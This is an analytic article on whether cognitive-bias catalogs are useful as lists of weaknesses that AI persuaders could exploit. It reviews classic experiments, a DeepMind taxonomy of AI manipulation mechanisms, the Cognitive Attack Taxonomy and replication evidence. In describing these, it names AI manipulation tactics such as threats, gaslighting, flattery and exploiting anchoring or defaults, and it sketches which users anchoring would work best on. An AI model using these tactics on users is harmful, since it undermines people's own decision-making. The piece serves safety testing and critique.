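# Cognitive bias catalogs as lists of weaknesses that AI persuaders could exploit

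## Heuristics, biases and four well-known findings

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment or choice from a stated norm of good reasoning. Psychologists and economists have named well over a hundred biases since the early 1970s, and writers have collected them in bias catalogs, which define each bias and usually give an example. People who study manipulation by AI systems have borrowed from these catalogs. Several lists of ways a machine might manipulate someone include anchoring, framing, defaults and loss aversion, four of the most famous findings in research on biases. A machine persuader is an AI system that tries to change the belief or choice of a person, called its target.

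Applying a bias catalog to AI persuasion treats it as a list of vulnerabilities, meaning features of a person's thinking that someone else can use to move that person against their own aims. This is sound only if the listed effects are real and large enough to use, if they are weaknesses, if using them is manipulation, and if the list covers what an AI persuader would do. The psychologists who ran the original experiments wanted to know how people judge odds and choose between risks, and how far this differs from what probability theory and decision theory prescribe.

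### Shortcuts and norms

The usual starting point is *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They argued that people judge uncertain quantities with a small number of heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give a quick judgment from little information. They compared this to judging distance by eye. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks, and this mostly works because distant things do look less sharp. But the same rule makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the direction of the error, which distinguishes a bias from an ordinary mistake.

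They described three such shortcuts. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With adjustment from an anchor, they start from an initial number and move away from it, usually not far enough.

Every bias is a departure from a norm, and in one of the article's experiments the norm is unusually clear. People read short personality sketches of professionals who, the experimenters told them, had been drawn at random from a group of 100. Some people learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Everyone then gave the probability that a particular sketch described an engineer. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities on evidence, determines how far the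 two sets of answers should differ. It multiplies the odds before the evidence, 7 to 3 for the first set of people and 3 to 7 for the second, by a factor that depends on the evidence. Both sets read the same sketch, so the factor is the same, and the first set's odds should be (7/3)², or about 5.4, times the second set's. But the two sets gave essentially the same probabilities. They correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3 when they had no sketch, but both answered 0.5 when the sketch held nothing relevant to the question.

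In another problem, sampling theory gives the correct answer. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The smaller hospital should expect roughly 55 such days a year and the larger one roughly 25, because small samples stray further from 50 percent.

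Not every norm rests on a theorem. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a rational person's probabilities should fit everything else the person believes, as well as being consistent with one another, though they conceded that no simple formal procedure can check this. A gambler who thinks that tails is due after a run of heads can hold consistent probabilities and still be wrong, because the same gambler also believes that earlier tosses don't affect the next one. The norms for choices come from decision theory, which Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes as a model of an idealized decision maker, not an attempt to describe real people. Calling a judgment biased therefore requires picking a standard, and critics have long argued that the standards in this literature are often the wrong ones.

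### Anchoring

The 1974 article describes its famous demonstration of anchoring in one paragraph. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than this number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this difference.

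In ordinary life, the first number a person hears often carries some information. A seller's asking price, for example, is a clue to what a house is worth, even though the seller has an interest in setting it high. A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so there is no good reason for it to affect anyone's estimate. The wheel also makes the experiment unlike real persuasion, since persuaders rarely tell people that they chose their figures at random.

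In a second experiment, which supplied no anchor, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that students would multiply the first few terms and extrapolate, so those who started with the large numbers would give higher estimates. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

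### Framing

A frame is a person's conception of the options, outcomes and odds in a decision, and it depends partly on how the problem is worded. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72 percent chose a program that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same programs, described by how many people would die. Only 22 percent chose the program in which 400 people would die for certain over the one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

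Under what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call the invariance criterion of rational choice, different descriptions of the same problem should not produce different preferences. Either program is compatible with this criterion, since a person can satisfy it by always preferring the sure thing or by always gambling. Each respondent saw only one version, so the experiment showed an inconsistency between the groups, not a contradiction in any one person's answers.

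A less famous problem in the 1981 article shows more directly how the way a choice is presented can leave people worse off. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In the first, 84 percent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Yet 73 percent of people picked the worse pair and 3 percent the better one. Tversky and Kahneman then showed the two pairs, already added up, to another 86 people, all of whom chose the better pair. A modified version with real payoffs produced a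 similar pattern.

The second problem is better evidence of vulnerability than the disease problem, which has no demonstrably right answer. In the second problem, most respondents accepted a deal when it was split into two choices, but nobody wanted it when they saw it whole.

### Loss aversion and the value function

Both results follow from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Tversky and Kahneman had proposed a few years earlier. In this theory, people judge outcomes by how much they gain or lose from a reference point, often their present situation, more than by the total they would end up with. Each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, a property called loss aversion.

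Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers to it. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Over three one-hour sessions a computer showed each student a series of bets, each beside seven sure amounts, and narrowed down the sure amount that the student found as good as the bet. The value function that they fitted has two parts:

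v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x is a loss

Here x is the change in money. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the effect of each extra dollar shrinks, and the loss weight λ determines how much more losses count than gains. They estimated these values separately for each student. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median loss weight was 2.25.

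Take an even bet, half a chance to lose 100 and half a chance to win some amount G, and suppose for simplicity that people treat the two halves as exactly equal. The bet is just acceptable when the value of the gain cancels the value of the loss:

G^0.88 = 2.25 × 100^0.88

Since 100^0.88 is about 57.5, the right-hand side is about 129.5. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.88 gives G = 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about 251. Someone with this value function turns down 50-50 bets that would pay 150 or 200 against a loss of 100, although such bets make money on average.

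The students were less cautious than the formula implies. When Tversky and Kahneman asked them directly what gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the median answer was $202. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which differ slightly for gains and losses. With the median weights from the same study, the required gain rises to about $274, even further from the students' answer. A fitted curve smooths over many choices, so 2.25 is best read as a summary of what 25 students did with bets whose outcomes did not affect their pay.

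Another comparison in the same study shows how much choices depend on the reference point. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The larger sum had to be $112, or $62 more than the original prize, to make up for the extra $30 of possible loss. The experimenters then raised all the fixed amounts by $70, so that no outcome was a loss. The students now compared an even chance of winning $50 or $120 with an even chance of winning $20 or some larger sum. This time an extra $29 was enough to make up for the $30 reduction in the smaller prize, so the extra gain needed to offset each dollar fell from about $2 to about $1.

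The value function also accounts for the disease problem. If the exponent for money is applied to lives, purely as an illustration, saving 200 people has a value of about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93, so the sure option is better. In the other frame, 400 certain deaths come to about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about 186, so the gamble is less bad. The loss weight multiplies both figures for deaths equally, so it does not affect the choice. The preference reverses because the value function is curved and the wording presents the outcomes as either gains or losses.

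### Defaults

A default is what happens to people who take no action. The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. Among those told that residents were not donors unless they opted in, 42 percent ended up as donors. Among those told that residents were donors unless they opted out, 82 percent did. Both groups could change their status with one click. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79 percent chose to be donors.

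National records showed the same pattern. In the European countries they compared, consent rates ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands where people had to sign up. Where consent was presumed, the lowest rate was Sweden's, at 86 percent, and most were above 99. Some of this gap arises because presumed-consent countries count everyone who has not objected as consenting. Actual donations differed far less. After controlling for factors such as religion, education and transplant facilities, a presumed-consent default was associated with an increase from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

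The other standard example came from pensions. *Savings in America*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes research by the economist Brigitte Madrian and the benefits executive Dennis Shea on the 401(k), a retirement plan run by American employers. Automatic enrollment more than doubled participation among newly hired employees. But the default also kept many of them at the contribution rate and in the investment fund their employer had set, and in many cases that rate was too low to get the employer's full matching payment.

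People tend to stay with a default, but the reasons are less clear. They may read it as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort or unpleasantness of deciding, or see any change as giving something up, which would be a form of loss aversion. Physical effort can explain little in the online experiment, where changing the default took a single click. But a person who takes the default as advice from someone better informed is not obviously reasoning badly, so the norm is harder to state than it was for the wheel of fortune. A further difficulty is that Johnson and Goldstein's group without a default chose much as the presumed-consent group did, so in this experiment the requirement to sign up, not presumed consent, moved people away from what they would otherwise have picked.

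### From experiments to catalogs

The 1974 article was already a small catalog of thirteen kinds of error under three heuristics, with six under representativeness, four under availability and three under anchoring. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky later reprinted it at the front of a collection with the same main title, alongside work by many other researchers. Researchers in psychology and behavioral economics kept adding findings, each with its own name, and compilers began to list them.

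Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases is probably the catalog that most people meet first. It holds about 245 entries, give or take a few that one could count as sub-entries, and three names appear twice. The list sorts them by the task in which the bias shows up:

| Task | Entries |
|---|---|
| Estimating a quantity or probability | 41 |
| Choosing between options | 47 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 35 |
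| Explaining the causes of events and behavior | 36 |
| Remembering | 61 |
| Reporting opinions | 25 |

The memory group is the largest, and much of it would be little use to a persuader. It includes childhood amnesia and the tip-of-the-tongue experience. Elsewhere the list includes the Weber–Fechner law, which concerns the perception of small differences in large quantities, and selection bias, which is a fault in how researchers draw samples. So the number of entries in a catalog is a poor guide to how many weaknesses a persuader could exploit.

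Catalog entries also leave out much of the experiments behind them. The 1974 article grouped errors by the shortcut that produced them, so a reader could work out when to expect each one. A list organized by task loses this. The entry for anchoring defines it as relying too heavily on one piece of information, but omits the wheel and the 20-point gap. The entry for loss aversion compares the pain of giving up an object with the pleasure of acquiring it, which differs from the bets of 1992. Most entries don't indicate how large the effect is or who showed it. These omissions don't harm someone looking up a term, but they become a problem when a reader takes the entry as evidence that the effect will work on the next person.

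### Four terms for weighing the evidence

Suppose that 40 people in an experiment estimate a percentage, 20 of them after seeing a high number and 20 after seeing a low one. The experimenters do not know it, but high numbers lead to an average estimate of 44 and low numbers to an average of 40. Estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average.

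The effect size, written d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Here it is 4/20, or 0.2. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the high number gives the higher estimate about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Percentages can be converted to the same scale, and the 72 and 22 percent in the disease problem correspond to a d of about 1.2, which is very large. We can't calculate d for the wheel of fortune from the 1974 article alone, because it reports medians and no measure of spread.

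A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result recurs. With 20 people in each group, chance alone would put the observed d anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8 in 95 of every 100 repeats. A single study of this size therefore proves little, whether or not it shows the effect. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed that experienced research psychologists overestimate how well results from small samples will replicate, and they counted this error among the biases. Other teams have since repeated several of the classic experiments with much larger samples.

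Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. The imaginary experiment reaches statistical significance by the usual test only if the observed d is at least 0.64, a gap of about 13 points when the true gap is 4. Fewer than one in ten such experiments would reach that threshold. If journals published only those, the average published effect would be more than three times the true one, even if every laboratory reported its data honestly.

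Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect between settings, people or versions of the experiment, beyond what sampling error produces. The average d of 0.2 might come from settings that all have an effect of 0.2, or from a mixture in which half have an effect of 0.5 and half have an effect of −0.1. In the second case, a persuader who knew only the average would move people slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended in half of the settings.

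## How bias catalogs became lists of manipulation mechanisms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, borrowed several biases for a list of ways a chatbot might manipulate people. Most of the 20 authors worked at Google DeepMind. AI companies already had rules against harmful outcomes, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, but outcomes are often hard to foresee. For example, persuading people to count calories may help one user and hurt another who is already underweight. The group therefore looked for harm in the process of persuasion. They count exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics as manipulation when it is likely to degrade someone's decision-making, so research on biases was an obvious place to look for methods.

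### Six mechanisms

The group sorted 37 features of AI models under six mechanisms of persuasion. They also ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to harm the decision-making process, but called the ranking inexact and invited others to contest it.

| Mechanism | Features | Examples | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | 4 | False expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
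| Manipulative strategies | 7 | Threats, gaslighting, scapegoating | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | 9 | Saying "I", a human-like face | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | 6 | Flattery, mirroring the user | Intermediate |
| Alteration of choice environment | 5 | Anchoring, default rule, decoy effect, reference-point framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalization | 6 | Adapting to a user's views or personality | Lower |

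The most familiar names from bias catalogs, such as anchoring and defaults, all appear under "alteration of choice environment". El-Sayed and colleagues describe the "manipulative strategies" as ways of taking advantage of biases and heuristics, but most of the seven are tactics people recognized long before anyone studied biases in a laboratory. Anchoring and defaults rank below these strategies because every conversation involves arranging information, if only by starting with one point and leaving others out. El-Sayed and colleagues consider this manipulative only in some cases, such as when the arrangement uses a bias to distract someone from the most relevant facts.

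They found their mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and kept only those that existing research clearly linked to persuasion. They offered the list only as a starting point, because they thought there were too many potential mechanisms, and too little research on them, to make an exhaustive list feasible. Because they relied on existing research, the list could not include a method that nobody had studied, however well it worked.

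El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to use the list. Testers could try to provoke a listed behavior, developers could instruct a model to avoid it, and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) could detect it in a model's answers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had already trained classifiers to detect fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, which all belong to the "manipulative strategies". Anchoring would be harder to detect, because the first number in a manipulative answer can look just like the first number in an honest one. DeepMind researchers ran experiments with AI persuaders in 2026.

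### What the five entries cite

El-Sayed and colleagues call the items under each mechanism "model features". The term fits flattery and threats, which a model can produce, but it fits anchoring less well, because anchoring is a tendency in people. It matters what each entry cites, because evidence of this tendency in people does not show that a model's ordinary output triggers it.

The source for anchoring is Furnham and Boo's 2011 review of the psychological literature. In the example, a user asks a chatbot for the "most important" political questions and gets a list of topics. But in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a number shifted people's estimates of another number, and a list of topics gives the user no number to adjust from. The list may well affect which issues the user thinks about, but that is a different effect and needs its own evidence.

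The entry on default rules cites a 2017 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, *Default rules are better than active choosing (often)*. Sunstein was defending many defaults, so the article is an odd source for a list of manipulation mechanisms. The group's example is a company that shows users sample uses of its model. A default takes effect when someone does nothing, as when an employee ignores the paperwork for an automatic pension plan and ends up enrolled. The samples may suggest what to ask, but nothing happens to a user who ignores them.

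The decoy effect occurs when adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. Suppose a phone company sells a cheap plan with 5 gigabytes of data and a more expensive one with 20, then adds a third that costs slightly more than the 20-gigabyte plan but includes only 15. Nobody should want the third plan, but it makes the 20-gigabyte plan look like a good deal, so more people may choose the 20-gigabyte plan. The evidence for this entry is a 1995 study by Josiam and Hobson on travel and tourism and a web page by The Decision Lab, a behavioral science consultancy. The page supports the group's AI example, in which one recommendation that differs greatly from a user's preferences could change how good the others seem. Such a recommendation need not be a worse version of any other option, so it may not be a decoy.

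Reference-point framing stays closest to its source, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on prospect theory. The entry accurately describes the theory's prediction about gains and losses, and adds that models can use it to manipulate users. Loss aversion has no entry, but El-Sayed and colleagues mention it earlier as an example of a heuristic, citing the 1992 study of 25 graduate students. In prospect theory, however, loss aversion is a property of how people value outcomes rather than a shortcut for judging them.

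Cherry-picking, the last of the five, is something a speaker does, not a bias in the listener. It is also the only one of the five for which the group cites work on AI, including a 2022 paper by a team at Meta that built a system to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The research cited for the other four studied people whom no AI system was trying to influence. Some other entries on the list have more direct evidence. For flattery, the group cites a 1997 study of computers that praised their users, and for mimicry, a 2013 study of trust in a virtual character. The group acknowledges that more research is needed on how the design of generative AI systems affects behavior.

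### Biases with serial numbers

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy goes further and gives biases serial numbers, much as security researchers number software flaws. CAT-2021-005, for example, is the fifth entry from 2021. Matthew Canham, a former FBI agent who founded the Cognitive Security Institute, presented the taxonomy at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2024. According to the abstract, *Hacking Things That Think* (2024), it then held over 350 entries and covered attacks on AI systems and animals as well as people.

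The taxonomy has three levels. A vulnerability is an opportunity for attack, an exploit is the mechanism that takes advantage of it, and a technique is a practical way to use the exploit. The taxonomy compares them to a threaded hole, the bolt that fits it and the wrench that turns the bolt. For example, the need most people feel to return favors is a vulnerability. The exploit is to make someone feel that they owe a favor. One technique is to ask for something unreasonable, wait for the refusal, and then ask for the smaller thing one wanted all along. The target sees the smaller request as a concession and feels obliged to make one in return.

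The compilers concede that the word "vulnerability" misleadingly implies a weakness, when they mean only a "potentiality for misuse". A computer's ability to encrypt files protects its owner, but a criminal who breaks in can use it to lock the files and demand a ransom. Likewise, people's tendency to return favors can be exploited, but the compilers argue that society would fall apart without it. Canham's formal definition covers any principle of cognitive processing that someone can manipulate either to an attacker's advantage or to the target's detriment, so a feature can qualify even if manipulating it doesn't harm the target.

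This definition is very broad. One of the compilers' examples is young people's ability to hear high-pitched sounds, which a device called the Mosquito exploits to drive teenagers away from an area. The compilers also count anyone who isn't completely open about their intentions as an attacker. Under this definition, even the ability to follow an argument could be a vulnerability, since a salesperson with an undisclosed commission can profit from it by making good arguments. A 2026 draft of the next version, the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *CATv.2.0*, is closer to the everyday meaning of "vulnerability" and describes cognitive vulnerabilities as often being "unhelpful biases".

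Each entry also has one of five grades for its supporting evidence. An entry is "theoretical" if an attack seems feasible but is unproven, and "proof of concept" if researchers have found it but nobody has documented it outside their tests. The next two grades, "observed in the wild" and "in common use", depend on reports of real attacks. The top grade, "well-established", is for entries that are both in common use and well documented to be effective. The third and fourth grades measure how widely attackers use a method, which can differ greatly from how well it works. Scam messages cost almost nothing to send, so a method can be very common and still fail nearly every time.

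The compilers want research or real-world observations behind every entry, and they don't want the taxonomy to become a repository of "fantasy or opinion". Many of the entries for biases fall short of this. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *Loss Aversion* page lists two references, but the pages for *Anchoring*, *Framing Effect*, *Decoy Effect*, *Negativity Bias* and *Egocentric Bias* list none:

| Entry | Number | Level | Grade | References |
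|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | CAT-2022-079 | Vulnerability | Well-established | 2 |
| Framing effect | CAT-2022-063 | Vulnerability | Well-established | 0 |
| Negativity bias | CAT-2022-087 | Vulnerability | In common use | 0 |
| Anchoring | CAT-2022-037 | Vulnerability | Observed in the wild | 0 |
| Decoy effect | CAT-2022-051 | Exploit | Observed in the wild | 0 |
| Egocentric bias | CAT-2022-056 | Vulnerability | Proof of concept | 0 |

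A reader can't tell from these pages why framing gets a higher grade than anchoring. Some grades are also hard to interpret. For example, egocentric bias here means overestimating one's own accomplishments, which people do on their own, so it is unclear what concept there is to prove.

Even the best-supported entry, on loss aversion, gives "prospect theory" as another name for it, although loss aversion is only one part of that theory. One of the entry's two references is a 1991 article that discusses loss aversion together with the endowment effect (people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it) and status quo bias (their tendency to leave things as they are). The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *All pages* index has a separate page for each of the three, and another for default bias. If people keep a default partly because changing it feels like a loss, these four entries may describe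 the same vulnerability. The index also includes phishing, neuro-linguistic programming and both high and low extraversion, so it mixes tendencies, tricks and personality traits.

The compilers' own example shows how loosely a bias can fit an attack. Scammers sent a text message that appeared to come from the recipient's bank, warning that the account had a negative balance and that the recipient would soon lose access to it. The compilers classify this scam at all three levels, with the threatened lockout and the negative balance as techniques, scarcity and the fear of missing out as exploits, and loss aversion as the vulnerability.

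But the scam doesn't depend on losses weighing more than gains. Someone who weighed them equally would still hurry to avoid losing access to their bank account if they mistakenly believed that the bank had sent the message. To find out whether loss aversion helped, researchers would have to test whether the text worked better than one offering an equally large gain, such as a refund. The compilers report no such comparison, so although their diagram describes the scam in terms of loss aversion, it doesn't show that loss aversion made the scam succeed.

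The comparison with software has limits too. An exploit that works on one copy of a program will usually work on others, because every copy of that version has the same flaw, but a bias is a tendency across a group. Even the disease problem shifted choices by only 50 percentage points, so up to half of the respondents might have picked the same program under either description. The compilers accept that vulnerabilities depend heavily on context and that an exploit fails on anyone who lacks the vulnerability behind it. In the abstract, Canham nonetheless promised a demonstration in which an AI system would assess a target's vulnerabilities, choose an exploit and techniques, and launch a simulated attack.

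### Biases in the EU AI Act

European law uses the same idea, mainly through official guidance. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't mention cognitive biases. An article on the OECD's website, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, had criticized an earlier draft for covering only subliminal techniques. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other sources of susceptibility. Article 5 also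 bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the guidelines count cognitive and emotional susceptibility among these vulnerabilities. An ordinary adult's tendency to anchor would not qualify, because it isn't due to any of those circumstances. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Under either ban, using a bias is illegal only if it also distorts behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

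### The case for borrowing

One good reason to start from bias research is that it gives safety testers, psychologists and lawyers a shared vocabulary, with terms such as anchoring that they can all look up. But people can use the same term to mean different things. MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains catalogs of security flaws and attacks, has an entry on influence through framing, which it rates low in both likelihood and severity. In that entry, framing means a style of conversation that slowly brings the target around to the attacker's point of view, for instance by avoiding the word "no". The disease problem involved no conversation or gradual change, so it provides little evidence that MITRE's kind of framing works.

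Bias research has some five decades of experiments behind it, while research on AI persuasion is young. Chatbots work mainly through text, as did many of the classic experiments. If a change of wording affects people when a psychologist prints it on a questionnaire, it is reasonable to expect some effect when a model writes it. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly expect findings about how messages affect different audiences to hold for messages from language models. This inference could fail because people talking to a chatbot, unlike those filling in a questionnaire about a disease, can ask for the same figures in other terms or distrust the answer because it comes from a machine.

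Finally, named biases are easy to turn into tests. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, has published a contractor's question sets, each testing one bias. They include 16 questions on framing (half worded as gains and half as losses), six on anchoring, and five on defaults (each with a control condition). An evaluator could adapt these to a chatbot by having it present the same choice in two ways and counting how many users pick each option.

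The agency has also tried to use biases for defense. Its ReSCIND program aims to slow hackers down by exploiting their cognitive vulnerabilities. Kim and colleagues (2025) used data from a ReSCIND project in which skilled professionals attacked simulated company networks, and tested whether differences in cognitive vulnerability predicted each person's tactics. A hypothesis this specific can turn out to be false, which is an advantage over a general warning that AI might be manipulative.

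### The argument in five premises

Someone who treats a bias catalog as a list of weaknesses that AI persuaders could exploit relies on five premises:

1. **The effects are real.** When other researchers repeat the experiments, the results recur.
2. **They are large enough to use.** A persuader who tries one on new people in a new setting can expect to change enough beliefs or choices to matter.
3. **They are weaknesses.** People who show the effect are reasoning badly, and are not making sensible use of the information they have.
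4. **Using them is manipulation.** A persuader who relies on the effect is doing something different from rational persuasion, which is influence by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.
5. **The list covers what machine persuaders do.** An AI system that manipulates people will do so mostly in ways that the catalog names.

If all five hold, a tester who checks a model against every entry has largely checked it for manipulation.

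The first four premises concern individual effects, so they can hold for framing but fail for decoys. If an effect isn't real or is too small to use, testers waste time and may raise false alarms. If it isn't a weakness, or if using it isn't manipulation, rules against using it could discourage honest advice, such as a sensible default for someone who doesn't want to choose. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy avoids the third premise by counting any potential for misuse as a vulnerability, but an effect's inclusion is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning.

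The fifth premise is that the list is complete. If it isn't, a model could pass every test and still manipulate people. El-Sayed and colleagues call their set of mechanisms incomplete, and the 2026 draft of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy describes itself as "non-exhaustive", but anyone who uses such a list as a checklist assumes it is complete. El-Sayed and colleagues also give one reason to doubt this premise. They argue that generative AI poses new risks partly because a chatbot can adjust its approach in real time as a user responds, yet none of their five entries under "alteration of choice environment" covers this.

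## Whether the listed effects replicate

The first premise is that the effects in a bias catalog are real. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested this by rerunning the original experiments on a large scale, often with dozens of laboratories using the same materials. They usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By this standard, the most famous biases have replicated well. Some other catalog entries have failed badly, and a few names cover several effects, only some of which replicate.

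### Anchoring on a number people consider

The Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. People in every sample did the same short tasks on a computer, so differences in procedure could not explain differences in results.

For anchoring, the team took four questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman. Participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before each estimate, they read a number that was clearly too low or too high. For example, some read that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, while others read that it is lower than 45,500 feet.

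All four questions produced a significant effect in all 36 samples, which is rare for a finding in psychology. The effect size d ranged from 1.17 for the distance question to 2.42 for the births question. This means a randomly chosen person who saw the high number would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who saw the low number about 80 percent of the time on the distance question and about 96 percent of the time on the births question.

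The original study's d of 0.93 isn't really comparable with the replication's, because it is an average over 15 questions from a differently designed experiment. The gap between them is therefore not evidence that anchoring has grown stronger. The replication also differs from the wheel of fortune experiment in that its anchors carry information. Both statements about Everest are true, and someone with no idea of its height learns a little from either of them. The replication shows that such statements move estimates, but it is weaker evidence that an arbitrary number would.

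*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), gathered 2,601 effect sizes, including 1,280 comparisons between high and low anchors. The average effect was 0.825 on a scale almost identical to d. The meta-analysis found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after correcting for it. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, such as one from the wheel of fortune in the famous experiment, or when it measured something different from the quantity people were estimating.

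It's hard to tell from a meta-analysis why one study found a larger effect than another, because studies differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied the conditions experimentally among 1,968 people, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. More extreme anchors increased the effect, and so did cognitive load (having something else to keep in mind). Attempts to correct the bias reduced it, as did anchors that carried less information about the answer. Rewards for accuracy made little or no difference. This fits the 1974 result better than it fits the meta-analysis, in which studies with rewards tended to find smaller effects.

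People who felt they knew more about a subject also shifted their estimates less toward the anchor. So the best target for an anchor would be a distracted person who knows little about the subject, and the best anchor would be an extreme number that still seems relevant. Someone asking a chatbot what an unfamiliar car repair should cost might fit that description, at least until they get a second quote.

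Anchoring effects are weaker when the estimate is a price that people would pay or accept. A meta-analysis of 53 such studies found a moderate average effect, smaller than the one in the early experiments. Guessing Everest's height costs nothing, but people deciding what to pay for something can draw on what they usually spend and how much they want it. The weaker effect matters for AI persuasion because a persuader who wants money needs to change what people will pay.

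### Numbers in the background

In all these experiments, people had some reason to think about the anchor. A bolder claim is that a number can shift judgments just by being nearby. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. If this were true, a persuader could plant numbers in product names, dates or filenames without anyone noticing.

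The effect has not replicated. In *Many Labs 2*, a successor to the first project, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated an experiment from the same 2008 article, in which people estimated sales of a phone whose model name contained a high or low number. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, a page in an open-science network's database of replications, reports a d of 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.09, which is hard to reconcile with even a third of the original effect.

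*Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) reports three more studies that used the 2008 method and found no significant effect on price estimates. The researchers did find robust anchoring when people first had to compare the quantity with the anchor, so the null results weren't due to a general inability to detect anchoring. They concluded that anchoring occurs only when people explicitly think about the number. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had separately reached a similar conclusion in Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*.

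The effect of anchors that people cannot consciously see has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records two close replications by Röseler and colleagues, both with samples large enough that the effect should have appeared if it existed. Neither found any sign of it, even after accounting for whether participants had noticed the flickering on the screen.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy has a single entry for anchoring, which doesn't distinguish the version that replicates from the versions that don't. A safety tester relying on it might flag every stray number in a model's answers and get mostly false alarms. A better test would look for numbers that the model presents for comparison with the quantity in question, such as a "typical" salary when the user is deciding how much to ask for.

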